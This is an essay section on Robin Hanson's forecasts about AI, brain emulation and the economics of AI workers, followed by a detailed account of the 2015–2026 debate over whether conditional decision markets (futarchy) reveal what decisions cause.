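In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. The audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterward. Hanson reported the count on his blog but thought it reflected little on him, since the more contrarian speaker usually gains in such debates. One listener, who admitted to already leaning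 toward Hanson, commented on LessWrong's *Hanson debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that Hanson was far more effective, and suspected this was because he restated each of Yudkowsky's points before answering it.

Afterward, in a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint in the book, Hanson wrote that the dispute came down to the size and power of the undiscovered insights into thinking in general, as opposed to thinking about particular subjects. If only a few great insights remain, a team that finds one might use it to find the next before anyone catches up. Hanson believed there were thousands of small ones, in which case no team can get far ahead.

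Like Hanson, Caplan (Econlib, 2013) expected any superintelligence to come gradually and from many sources, but he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. Caplan thought people should learn about the world by observing it, and no one had observed a mind that made itself steadily smarter.

### Asking researchers how far they had come

Hanson based his estimate of when hand-built AI would arrive partly on his own career. In 1983 he read about impressive new AI demonstrations, concluded that machines would soon out-think people, and left graduate school to work on AI. He was wrong, and he later noticed that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950.

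He also relied on his informal poll of AI researchers. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson describes how the poll began at a 2012 conference on uncertainty in AI, where several people who had spent twenty years in his old field agreed with his guess that the field had come 5 to 10 percent of the way. Over the next five years he asked experts he met the same question. He always asked about the field as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier, because he reasoned that people would otherwise pick whichever areas had done well.

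Melanie Mitchell said 5 percent for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan said 10 percent for representing knowledge. Wendy Hall put computer-assisted training at less than 1 percent. Claire Cardie gave 20 percent for natural language processing, the highest figure for a field where computers had not already passed human ability. Two experts thought computers had matched people two decades earlier in constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that obey a set of rules, as in scheduling.

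AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, extrapolated from these answers, as Hanson had, and from those in a much larger 2016 survey. It reports the results in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI).

| Answers used | Years to human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Hanson's poll, 2012 to 2017 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, researchers with at least 20 years in their subfield | 142 |
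| 2016 survey, all researchers | 36 |
| 2016 survey, answers about deep learning or machine learning as a whole | 32 |

The forecast depended on who was asked and about what. Experienced researchers in narrow subfields gave forecasts of a century or more, while people asked about machine learning as a whole gave forecasts of a few decades. Hanson's rule of defining fields as they stood twenty years earlier guards against one bias but introduces another, because it leaves out progress made by methods that cut across the old fields. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on large amounts of data, was such a method.

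The arithmetic also assumes that progress continues at a constant speed. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, updated until 2020) records whether each person had seen progress speed up. Hardly anyone who answered in the first three years had. But in 2015 the data expert David Kelley reported acceleration over the previous two or three years, and in 2016 Henry Kautz, on language, and Jeff Legault, on robotics, both reported it over the previous five. Hanson had added all of these answers to his own post, so his poll included reports of the acceleration that would invalidate its average.

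### Dates and bets

Hanson kept to long forecasts after language models became famous. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he saw no difference between the AI boom of the time and earlier ones. He argued that if progress comes in many small steps and nobody knows how many remain, it would be a strange coincidence to be only five years from the end. He also doubted researchers' fifty-year forecasts, because they gave different dates when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He thought AI risk took up far too large a share of serious thinking about the future.

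In 2020, soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, Hanson bet that the GPT line would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. He lost. On Metaculus, 362 people forecast the outcome in *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language* (2020).

Hanson gave his fullest forecast in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated answer written when GPT-3 was still in the news. His median date for human-level AI was about 2150. He was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on that too. He guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first.

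He also said he would watch how much the world pays for AI compared with human labor. That share had long been tiny and was rising very slowly, and he would start to worry once it became large. This is a sensible test, since customers won't pay much for a demonstration that works only in the laboratory. It is also close to the test he had already chosen for his bet, where the money arrived much faster than he expected.

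### What AI systems can do in 2026

AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Opinion among programmers changed quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy called such agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

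In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. They can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it. In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, a lecture to economists, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who thought most of his colleagues were feeling grief.

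Jason Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers with a staff of about thirty-five. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with today's AI could reproduce most of that work, a claim many of his former colleagues disliked. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

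This doesn't prove that machines match most people in every intellectual field, which was the definition of human-level AI Hanson was given, but it is hard to reconcile with a median of 2150. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers in Hanson's poll estimated that language was 10 to 20 percent of the way to human level. At the same speed, the rest would have taken at least most of a century, but software that writes, translates and programs well arrived in about ten years.

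Hanson's views on the shape of progress have held up better. Several companies sell general AI systems of similar ability, thousands of others build on them, and no project has yet pulled far ahead of the rest. The best AI forecasters come from small specialist firms such as FutureSearch, and Alexander estimates that ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. Modern systems also got much of their ability from training on an immense quantity of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on stored knowledge.

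Yudkowsky can point to how general the systems are. One model writes code, proves theorems and forecasts elections, and firms did not have to assemble it from a market of separate parts. He has admitted that deep learning advanced faster and earlier than his 2008 account to Hanson suggested. But his central claim was about systems that do AI research better than people, and events have only begun to test it. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who leads research at Anthropic, has warned that fully automated AI research could set off explosive growth within three years (Cole, 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a call for an international effort to manage the speed of such work, according to 80,000 Hours, which produces Wiblin's program.

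### How far emulation has come

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or a mouse's. Scientists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nematode worm since 1986, and they still can't derive all of the worm's behavior from it. The diagram leaves out the strength and timing of synapses and whether each one excites or inhibits the next cell. It also leaves out the chemicals that cells release to neighbors they aren't wired to, which can make the same circuit behave differently when the worm is hungry.

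Researchers are further along with the fly than its size would suggest, because they have complete maps and have built simple working models from them. For the mouse, the largest result is a map of one cubic millimeter of the part of the brain that handles vision, which the MICrONS consortium published in April 2025. It contains about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the living mouse watched videos. Having both activity and wiring for the same cells lets researchers test models of how structure produces behavior, which a map alone does not allow.

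A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that photographing one would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Paying people to correct the software's tracing errors would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so at the same price per neuron the corrections alone would cost roughly $9 trillion to $26 trillion. Mapping a human brain will therefore have to wait for software that traces neurons almost without mistakes. That software will most likely come from better AI, which is one more reason to expect other AI to come before emulated brains.

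For people to hire an emulation, it would also need connections between neurons that change, which *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) lists among the things an emulation must reproduce. Without them, it might have the scanned person's habits but couldn't remember that morning's instructions.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of data, rather than computers or algorithms, now holds the field back. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain. They consider faithful emulation increasingly plausible for animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, perhaps within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. The Allen Institute, a Seattle research institute that employs one of the report's contributors, describes a human emulation as "likely a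 few decades away" in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

A few decades would be well within the century that Hanson allowed for ems in his book, so his date for emulation may still turn out right. But the report is evidence against his view that ems would come before other AI. It also bears on his warning that ems could appear suddenly if cell models came last, because a shortage of data on how cells behave makes that sequence more likely, if ems arrive at all.

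*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on LessWrong, reverses Hanson's question. It asks whether emulation could come soon enough to help people through the development of superintelligence, for instance by multiplying the thinking of humans they trust.

Hanson has continued to present the em scenario, including in a 2026 talk in Puerto Rico that used the full title of his book and that the Foresight Institute recorded. His forecasts of other AI have loosened somewhat. The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming* lists the topics of an interview with him, including full human-level AI within the next 60 to 90 years, well before 2150, and a pause in innovation lasting several centuries. He has come to worry that falling birth rates will leave too few people to keep inventing, so he now sees a risk that progress will stop before either ems or other AI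 arrive.

### What carries over to AI workers

Hanson's growth argument applies to other kinds of AI as well as to emulated brains. His 1998 model counted any machine able to replace a worker. In his 2150 forecast, he expects output to double every few months or faster if factories could make AI workers of any kind and everything else the factories need.

Ems, however, would be about as good as people at nearly everything from the first day, while current AI is very good at some tasks and poor at others. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model around this kind of unevenness. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If AI reduces eight weeks of a ten-week project to nothing, the project still takes two weeks, so the firm can finish at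 most five times as many projects, however fast the AI becomes. Furman's ten remaining advisers are one such weak link.

Jones expects weak links to slow the effect of AI for decades but not to cancel it. If AI eventually does nearly every task, he thinks growth in American income per person, which has averaged about 2 percent a year for 150 years, could exceed 5 percent. That would still be far slower than a doubling every few months. Others have bet on growth closer to Hanson's view. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 that American output per person will rise at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one partner stake $240,000 that it won't. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Hanson is not part of the bet.

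Hanson's account of copying applies almost completely to AI models. A company trains a model once and runs as many copies as it has computers for, which is how 10,000 agents could work on one theorem. An agent that starts with everything its original knew, does a single job and then ends is very close to what Hanson calls a spur. Using such agents also avoids the awkward part of his account, since nobody has to persuade a human-like mind to accept that it will end when the job is done.

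Hanson's wage argument also applies to other kinds of AI. Where several companies offer equally good AI, competition should push the price of its work down toward the cost of the computers, and pay for people who do the same work will fall toward that price. But an em would receive her wage and pay for her own hardware, while an AI model's owner receives the payment for its work and can refuse to let anyone else copy it. Hanson assumed that too many ems would be willing to work for any of them to keep wages up, but only a handful of companies can train the best models, so prices might stay well above cost for as long as those companies keep their lead.

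In the em world, investors have to search for people with the right character. AI developers can shape a model's character directly during training, making it tireless and agreeable, and customers then choose among the results. Caplan's picture of docile, robot-like labor therefore fits AI agents better than ems. Hanson's replies to that picture drew on evidence about human workers, so they may not hold for AI.

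Most of the social detail in the book depends on ems having human minds. The clans, childhood fame, retirement, horror of mind theft, and guesses about religion and early rising all assume that ems are scanned from people with human pasts. The assumption that engineers can make only small adjustments also depends on this, and it fails for AI systems that their makers retrain every few months. Even the dense cities depend on ems wanting to talk face to face without delay, whereas programs that exchange text can work with delays.

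Hanson thought living people would be safe because ems would depend on the same laws as humans. That reason would not hold if other AI came first, and this is the loss that matters most to them. An AI agent has no savings to protect or old age to plan for. Hanson recognized part of this when he wrote that a world of emulations would hold much more of what most people value than one run by other kinds of AI.

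## 2015 to 2026: do conditional markets show what a decision causes?

Early objections to futarchy concerned what the welfare measure should count and whether rich traders could distort the prices. Since 2015, rationalists have argued more about whether a decision market's prices would show a government what a decision causes, even with a perfect measure and no manipulation.

A conditional estimate is what to expect on learning that someone chose an option, while a causal estimate is what choosing it would bring about. If a neighbor calls an ambulance, people who hear of it should expect bad news about his health, but calling ambulances doesn't make people ill. Hanson's rule compares E[W|N] with E[W|Q], the welfare traders expect under a new policy (N) and under the status quo (Q). A country would rather compare E[W|do(N)] with E[W|do(Q)], where "do" means that somebody imposes the choice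 regardless of the circumstances that would normally lead to it.

The two comparisons can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose traders think a company may be in hidden trouble, and the board will find out before deciding whether to dismiss the CEO.

| Condition of the company | Chance | Share value if CEO stays | Share value if CEO goes | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trouble | 60% | $90 | $100 | Dismiss |
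| Sound | 40% | $120 | $115 | Keep |

On average, the shares are worth $106 if the CEO is dismissed and $102 if he stays, so a shareholder who has to choose now should want him dismissed. But the board will dismiss him only if the company is in trouble, so the shares sell for $100 in the market conditional on his dismissal and $120 in the market conditional on his staying. Those prices make it seem that keeping him adds $20 a share.

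Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual case for refunds, using a race in which the Democratic candidate, Platner, might drop out. A trader who bets on how the Democrats would do without him does not have to predict whether he will leave. That is true, but the price she will pay still depends on why she thinks he would leave. If the most likely reason is a scandal that would also hurt his replacement, she will pay less for the contract than the effect of his departure alone would justify.

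This is the decision selection bias that Hanson discussed as early as 1999. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, he gives a case much like the one in the table, where following the prices would lead a board to keep a CEO it should dismiss. He chose the numbers to make the distortion as bad as possible, and he shows many other cases where following the prices leads to good decisions. He concludes that the problem is rare.

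### Kim Jong-un, Newcomb and the no-fly zone

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), published on LessWrong, is an early general statement of the objection. In its example, Americans are about to choose between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush and fear that Kim Jong-un will launch a nuclear attack. The world is in one of seven equally likely states. Nobody knows which, but everyone knows that the choice of president does not affect whether Kim attacks.

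| | States in which Clinton wins | States in which Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim keeps power and attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Kim keeps power and doesn't attack | 1 | 1 |
| Rebels overthrow Kim | 1 | 2 |

Kim attacks in two of the seven states regardless of who is president, so the causal risk is 2/7 for both candidates. But he attacks in one of the three states in which Clinton wins and in one of the four in which Bush wins. Traders would price the risk at 33 percent under Clinton and 25 percent under Bush, and voters who trusted the prices would elect Bush even though that wouldn't lower the risk.

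A reader objected that if voters knew before the election whether Kim had fallen, the two prices would be equal, at 50 percent if he had survived and zero if he hadn't. Anders_H answered that someone who bets today has to allow for everything that might happen before the decision, and that people won't agree on which events matter. Separate markets for every combination of events would soon become unmanageable, since ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 combinations. Anders_H and other members of a Boston LessWrong group could find only one sure solution, an absolute commitment to choose the president by the market prices on a fixed date.

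In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in decision theory, connected the problem to Newcomb's paradox. In that puzzle, one box holds $1,000, and a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a second, closed box only if it expects you to take the closed box alone. Traders would price the payoff near $1 million if you take one box and near $1,000 if you take both, so a futarchy would take one box. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, also recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. Hanson had noted the link in his 2002 slides.

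Evidential decision theory, which some philosophers defend, does not seem to justify basing decisions on the market's conditional estimates. For a single person, it differs from causal decision theory mostly in strange cases with predictors, because someone deciding for herself usually knows her own reasons. Traders don't know the decider's reasons, so for them conditional and causal estimates differ even in ordinary decisions about chief executives and treaties.

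*Prediction market does not imply causation*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, compared conditional markets to observational studies in medicine, which find that two things go together without showing that one causes the other. One example came from a play-money market, where traders put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and prices implied 5.4 percent if it didn't. Dynomight thought the most likely explanation was that NATO and Russian planes would clash. But the same prices could arise if a no-fly zone had no effect on the risk of a launch and only revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to send tanks.

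### Two coins

In June 2025 Dynomight repeated the argument and called the problem futarchy's fundamental flaw. In the example, coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way, and there is a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads. Traders can buy a contract on each coin that pays $1 for heads. The organizers flip only the coin with the higher price and refund all bets on the other.

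Anyone who has to choose a coin now should choose A. But suppose there is a chance *r* that everyone will learn B's true nature before the choice. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses, the organizers flip A, and B's buyers get their money back. Otherwise they flip B. The chance that they flip B is 1 − 0.41*r*, and the chance that they flip it and get heads is 0.59, so a contract on B is worth

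0.59 ÷ (1 − 0.41*r*)

With no chance of news, B sells for 59 cents. At *r* = 0.5 it sells for about 74 cents, and even a 5 percent chance of news lifts its price above A's. If the news then fails to arrive, the organizers flip the worse coin. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss can be larger. If B had a 40 percent chance of being the heads coin and *r* were 0.6, B would sell for 62.5 cents, still more than A.

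Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, set up the puzzle as a market and promised to reveal what kind of coin B was 24 hours before the close. According to the site's newsletter, reposted as *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon pushed B to about 90 percent, though everyone knew A was the better coin. Another user added markets on the prices, but the gap remained.

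The prices were correct by the time the market closed, because B's nature was public by then. Dynomight acknowledged this and described a version in which the error could last until the close. The organizers would draw a number from 1 to 30 each day, closing the market at once on a 1 and revealing the coin on a 2. Each event is equally likely to come first, so *r* is 0.5, and if the close came first, B would sell for about 74 cents until the end.

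The Manifold newsletter argued that the experiment was too artificial to condemn futarchy, because traders knew the exact odds, the news was certain to come before the decision, and the market alone chose between the coins. It compared this to condemning representative government because someone can draw ten districts in which a party with 40 percent of the vote wins six seats. But the exact odds only make the effect easy to see, and news often does arrive after people bet and before somebody decides.

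Dynomight also proved that no payout formula can solve the problem if it refunds a bet when the final price is below some threshold and otherwise pays according to the price paid, the final price and the result. Suppose two traders agree that the bet has a 50 percent chance of counting and that, if it counts, the coin has a 70 percent chance of landing heads. If it doesn't count, one trader thinks the chance of heads is 50 percent and the other thinks it is 10 percent, so their overall estimates are 60 and 40 percent. They will still pay the same price under any such formula, because both get refunds in the cases they disagree about.

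The theorem is correct as stated, now that Dynomight has fixed a gap a reader found. But it shows only that one price can't always reveal a trader's overall estimate. A futarchy needs less, because it only has to rank the options correctly, and it has a second market whose bets count when the first market's are void. The two-coin example is the evidence that the ranking can be wrong too.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that the reasoning behind high bids works only for people whose bids don't affect the decision. Someone may pay 45 cents for a coin she thinks has a 40 percent chance of heads if she expects the organizers to flip it only after better-informed people have driven the price above 50. But if she pushed the price above 50 herself, it reflects no new information, and she should sell. Dynomight accepted that the last bidder has a reason to be honest,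 but worried that everybody would then wait until the last second to bid.

### Price, information, decision

Hanson agreed that both versions of the coin market give badly biased prices. He explained that in both, traders set prices before information arrives that somebody then uses to decide. His advice about this order of events was "Don't do that", and most of his remedies change it.

One remedy is to let the prices decide at a moment everyone knows in advance. The decision then can't rest on information that traders lack, so they needn't fear that it will reveal something new. Hanson would measure prices over a short period and pay traders extra to bring in their information just before it begins. His 2007 design instead averaged prices over each of two consecutive weeks. The longer period makes it more expensive for a rich trader to keep a price distorted, but it also allows more selection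 bias, because news can arrive in the meantime.

Another solution is to let insiders trade. In the CEO example, directors who know the company is in trouble would sell shares in the market for keeping the CEO until the price fell from $120 to $90. The price in the dismissal market would stay at $100, so the markets would correctly favor dismissal. But the law generally forbids directors from trading on such knowledge, and insiders may not care enough about the profit to reveal what they know. A government could publish the information instead, as Hanson wanted central banks to do.

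When the decision date is unknown, he would make waiting one of the options. Suppose the organizers in the coin example can choose the date and are sure to learn B's nature eventually. Each day they offer contracts on flipping A today, flipping B today and waiting. A bet on flipping B today counts only if they flip it before any news arrives, so it is worth 59 cents, while a bet on A is worth 60. A bet on waiting is worth 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84 cents, because they can flip B if it turns out to be the heads coin and A if it doesn't. Waiting, the correct choice, now has the highest price. The drawback is that this requires a new set of markets at every possible decision date.

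Hanson also proposed leaving some decisions to chance. An organization could roll two dice and, if both came up one (about one time in 36), flip a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Contracts that counted only in those cases would give causal estimates, because a coin flip reveals nothing about the world. Since adopting policies at random could be expensive, he later suggested randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise accept.

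For elections, Hanson suggested bets that count only if the vote is almost tied, since the winner is then close to random. Dynomight liked the idea but pointed out that if one candidate would undermine the legitimacy of a narrow loss, the market could make the opponent look dangerous, even if the opponent would govern better after a clear win.

Dynomight asked several times whether Hanson was claiming that prices converge on causal estimates in general. Hanson said he took no position on which kind of estimate people should want, but that traders and deciders should use the same one. So he was defending a way of running decision markets, while Dynomight was attacking the belief that any pair of conditional prices shows what a decision would cause.

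### The Bronze Bull

Hanson's remedies mainly address cases where someone knows something that traders don't. In January 2026 a LessWrong contributor argued that traders' own beliefs could do the same damage, even if the prices made the decision. The example was a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity, which everyone knows would be a waste. But if traders believe that a market would approve such a thing only when confidence in the economy was high, approval becomes a sign that the economy is doing well.

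Suppose welfare will be 110 in good times and 90 in bad times, the two are equally likely, and the bull would cost 2 points either way. If approval means an 80 percent chance of good times, and rejection means an 80 percent chance of bad times, the expected scores are:

- If the bull is approved: 0.8 × 108 + 0.2 × 88 = 104
- If the bull is rejected: 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 90 = 94

The bull wins by 10 points, though it lowers welfare by 2. The same mechanism could lead to the rejection of a useful policy. A bailout that adds 8 points in bad times and costs 2 in good times raises welfare by 3 on average. If times are bad in 80 percent of the cases where the bailout is approved, the market prices welfare at 100 with the bailout and 106 without it, so the bailout is rejected.

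Making a few decisions at random barely helps. If the government ignored the prices 5 percent of the time and flipped a coin instead, times would be good in 78.5 percent of the cases where it approved the bull, down from 80 percent. The prices would be about 103.7 with the bull and 94.3 without it. The bull would still win unless coin flips settled more than five out of six decisions.

That calculation assumes that every bet counts, however the government reached its decision. If bets count only when the coin decides, the prices are correct, at 98 with the bull and 100 without it. A reader of Overcoming Bias asked whether the market under Hanson's 5 percent rule would also have to be conditional on the random cases. It would. Suppose rejection contracts count only when the government randomly rejects a bull that the prices had approved. These rejections happen in the same promising times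 as approvals, so the contracts are worth 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 90 = 106. Approval contracts are worth 104, so the difference correctly shows that the bull lowers the value by 2 points. Hanson's rule can therefore work with this change, but the rejection contracts would count in only one of every twenty approved cases, so few people would bother to trade them.

The critic assumed the 80 percent, and it is hard to see where it would come from if the final price decides. Approval can signal good times only if good news raises the price of the approval contracts more than that of the rejection contracts. Suppose traders don't start out believing that approval signals good times. Good news then raises both prices equally, the bull stays 2 points behind, and it is rejected in good times and bad, so traders have no reason to start believing it. The example shows that a market could go wrong in this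 way, but not, as the critic claimed, that it usually would.

The critic argued that traders would settle on a superstition of this kind because it saves them money. Someone who expects bad times could put all her money into the rejection market, where bets will probably count, instead of splitting it between two markets and having half of it refunded. But she would do better still in an ordinary market on future welfare, which never refunds anyone and which a futarchy could easily run.

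If the superstition did take hold, a rich trader could profit by breaking it. Suppose that just before the close, approval contracts trade at 104 and rejection contracts at 94, so the bull is about to pass. Everyone has already traded on the news, and people put the chance of good times at 80 percent. If a trader now buys rejection contracts until their price is above 104, the bull fails, but the economy is no worse than it was, so her contracts are worth about 106, more than she paid. A trader who can't afford to push the price that far gets a refund and gains nothing, so the error might last in a market with little money.

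The bailout is a better example for the critic because it doesn't rely on superstition. A bailout is useful mainly in bad times, so sensible traders would approve it more readily on bad news, and approval would be a real sign of trouble. This distorts prices more when traders learn more from the decision itself. They learn little if prices already reflect most of the news before the decision period, but they could learn a lot in a sudden crisis, when each bank knows only its own losses.

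### A bet on tomorrow's price

Scott Alexander, who has promoted prediction markets for years, calls this kind of confusion the fatal flaw of conditional markets. In Astral Codex Ten's January 2026 *Mantic Monday*, he proposed a way around it. An organizer would run the usual pair of markets on how the economy will do under each party. In a second pair, traders would predict what the first pair's prices will be on the day before the election.

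In his example, there is a 25 percent chance that somebody strikes oil before the election, which would help both the economy and the Republicans. Whether or not that happens, the Democrats' policies would add 3 points more to growth than the Republicans' would.

| | No oil (75%) | Oil (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth under Democrats | 5% | 10% |
| Growth under Republicans | 2% | 7% |
| Chance that Republicans win | 50% | 90% |

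Because a Republican victory suggests that there is oil, ordinary conditional markets would price growth at about 3.9 percent under the Republicans and 5.3 percent under the Democrats. That gap of 1.4 points is less than half the true gap of 3 points. On the eve of the election, however, everyone will know whether there is oil. The eve prices will be 2 percent for the Republicans and 5 percent for the Democrats if there is no oil, or 7 and 10 percent if there is. With a 25 percent chance of oil, today's forecast of those prices is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 7 = 3.25 percent for the Republicans and 6.25 percent for the Democrats, which gives the correct gap.

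Like Hanson's advice about timing, the method relies on prices set after the news and just before the decision. Its advantage is that people can have the estimate months in advance. Alexander admitted that it fails if something hidden still influences the vote. For example, each voter might vote Republican because her own business was doing well, before any statistic showed that the whole economy was.

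Anyone who bets on tomorrow's price also has a reason to manipulate that price tomorrow. And traders have little reason to set a sensible price on an option that is certain to lose. Once they learn that coin B always lands tails, they know that bets on it will be void, so its price might stop at 40 cents as easily as at zero. The second market would then price B at 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.40, or about 75 cents, and A would lose again. This second problem is smaller in an election, because both candidates usually still have a chance the day before. Hanson added a link to the proposal on January 30, writing only that Alexander "thinks he has a solution".

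### What the theorems require

Computer scientists had studied refunds and incentives before most of this debate. In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm considered someone who asks an expert how likely each option is to succeed and then picks the most likely one. They showed that the usual scoring rules, which treat success and failure alike, can reward the expert for lying.

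The logarithmic rule behind Hanson's market maker shows why. Suppose option X has a 60 percent chance of success, option Y has a 5 percent chance, and *b*, the size of the stakes, is 100. If the expert reports honestly, the decider takes X, and her expected score, not counting the fixed sum, is about −67. If she claims that X is hopeless, the decider takes Y, and she can report Y's 5 percent truthfully for an expected score of about −20. She earns about $47 more by steering the decider to Y, because Y's outcome is easier to predict and her claim about X is never tested.

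Othman and Sandholm found scoring rules for a single expert that avoid this problem by treating success and failure differently. But in a market with many traders, someone may still gain by steering the choice toward a worse option. The trader described earlier, who made $5 a share by getting a good CEO dismissed, is an example.

Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues worked out when traders do best by reporting their forecasts honestly, in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014). Every option must have some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are, and payments must grow as that chance shrinks. If an option has a 5 percent chance, bets on it must pay 20 times the normal amount. The expected payment is then 0.05 × 20 = 1 times the normal amount, the same as if the option were certain to be chosen, so a trader has no reason to misreport her forecast.

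Dynomight had suggested much the same thing in 2022 for markets on whether a blogger would lift a ban on a commenter. If the price of an appeal ends above 25 percent, the blogger reads it and the bets count. If it ends below, a die roll gives the appeal a one-in-ten chance of being read anyway, in which case the stakes are ten times as large.

Such a market rewards honest trading but is risky for the sponsor. The sponsor of the bridge market described earlier could lose at most $69, but that limit would rise to $1,386 if the payments were 20 times as large. The result also assumes that each trader considers only her current trade and doesn't care which option the decider takes, so it doesn't protect against a landlords' association that wants a housing bill to fail.

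*No futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a LessWrong reply to Dynomight, proposes making the decision at random 0.1 percent of the time and counting bets only then. The rest of the time, the decider could use the prices freely. Commenters objected that nobody would do an hour's research for a bet with a one-in-a-thousand chance of counting. The reply's solution is to raise the subsidy a thousandfold. A sponsor who would have spent $10,000 promises $10 million instead and pays an insurer slightly more than $10,000 to cover the promise. One commenter suggested that the sponsor run a thousand markets and announce that only one, picked at random, will count, so that traders could use the same money in all of them.

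Raising the stakes also matters for manipulation. The critic behind the Bronze Bull example imagined a contractor betting in a system where chance decides 1 percent of cases and officials follow the prices in 80 percent of the others. The contractor's bets would count only about once in 200 times, so it could risk losing nearly 160 times the value of the contract and still expect to come out ahead. An honest trader who bet against it would also be paid only once in 200 times, but her money would be tied up every time. Larger subsidies and insurance would encourage honest traders to take the other side, but somebody would have to guarantee very large payments in rare cases. The critic's further claim, that no price can keep reflecting a decision's effects once people act on it, doesn't follow, because bets that count only when chance decides pay nothing for guessing how officials will respond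 to the prices.

Ordinary institutions may already be unpredictable enough to help a little. *No futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* gives the example of President Trump's tariffs. It estimates that stock prices fell only about a tenth as much as they would have if traders had been sure the tariffs would stay, because traders expected the president to respond to the fall. Prices still fell because he might not have responded.

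A decider can avoid randomness by asking for less information. *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), by Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, considers an expert who recommends one option and is paid according to how well it turns out. An expert who will receive 1 percent of a project's value, for example, has an incentive to recommend the most valuable project. The decider learns which option is best and roughly how good it is, but gets no reliable estimate of the options it turned down. That might suit a company hiring a consultant, but futarchy is supposed to show the public how much better one policy is than another.

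### Ford's features markets

There is little evidence from real organizations. In the 2000s Ford ran internal markets in which employees traded on whether possible car features would interest customers. Each market was meant to settle according to conventional research, which was expensive, so Ford hoped to use the prices to decide which features were worth testing. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) found that high prices were roughly accurate, but low and middling prices were far too optimistic. Features that traded below their starting price never reached the required level of interest.

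The critic of the Bronze Bull thought this was probably decision selection bias. An employee may think an in-car vacuum cleaner is a silly idea, but her bet counts only if managers pay to test it, and in that case they presumably know something in its favor. She should therefore bid more than her own opinion would justify.

The data can't confirm that guess, though it is reasonable. Ford told Cowgill and Zitzewitz that some of the features had never been shown to customers, and that their markets may have been canceled instead of settling at zero. If so, the low-priced contracts may not have been overpriced. Ford also changed the rules partway through, because settling the markets would have revealed to employees which features had tested well. From then on, traders were mostly guessing what other traders would think. Managers also chose which features to test, so even a clear result would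 show nothing about a market whose prices make the decision.

Manifold users have tried that arrangement at very small scale. A player called Tumbles played them in a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors, fixing each move in advance and then opening a market on each of the three replies. The users' side played whichever reply had the highest price at a set time, and bettors on the other two got their money back. The users won 4–3, but a player choosing at random would win half of such matches. Hanson hoped to run laboratory experiments to test which rules for turning a history of conditional prices into a decision work best with real people.

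## 2014 to 2026: futarchy in use and the prediction-market boom

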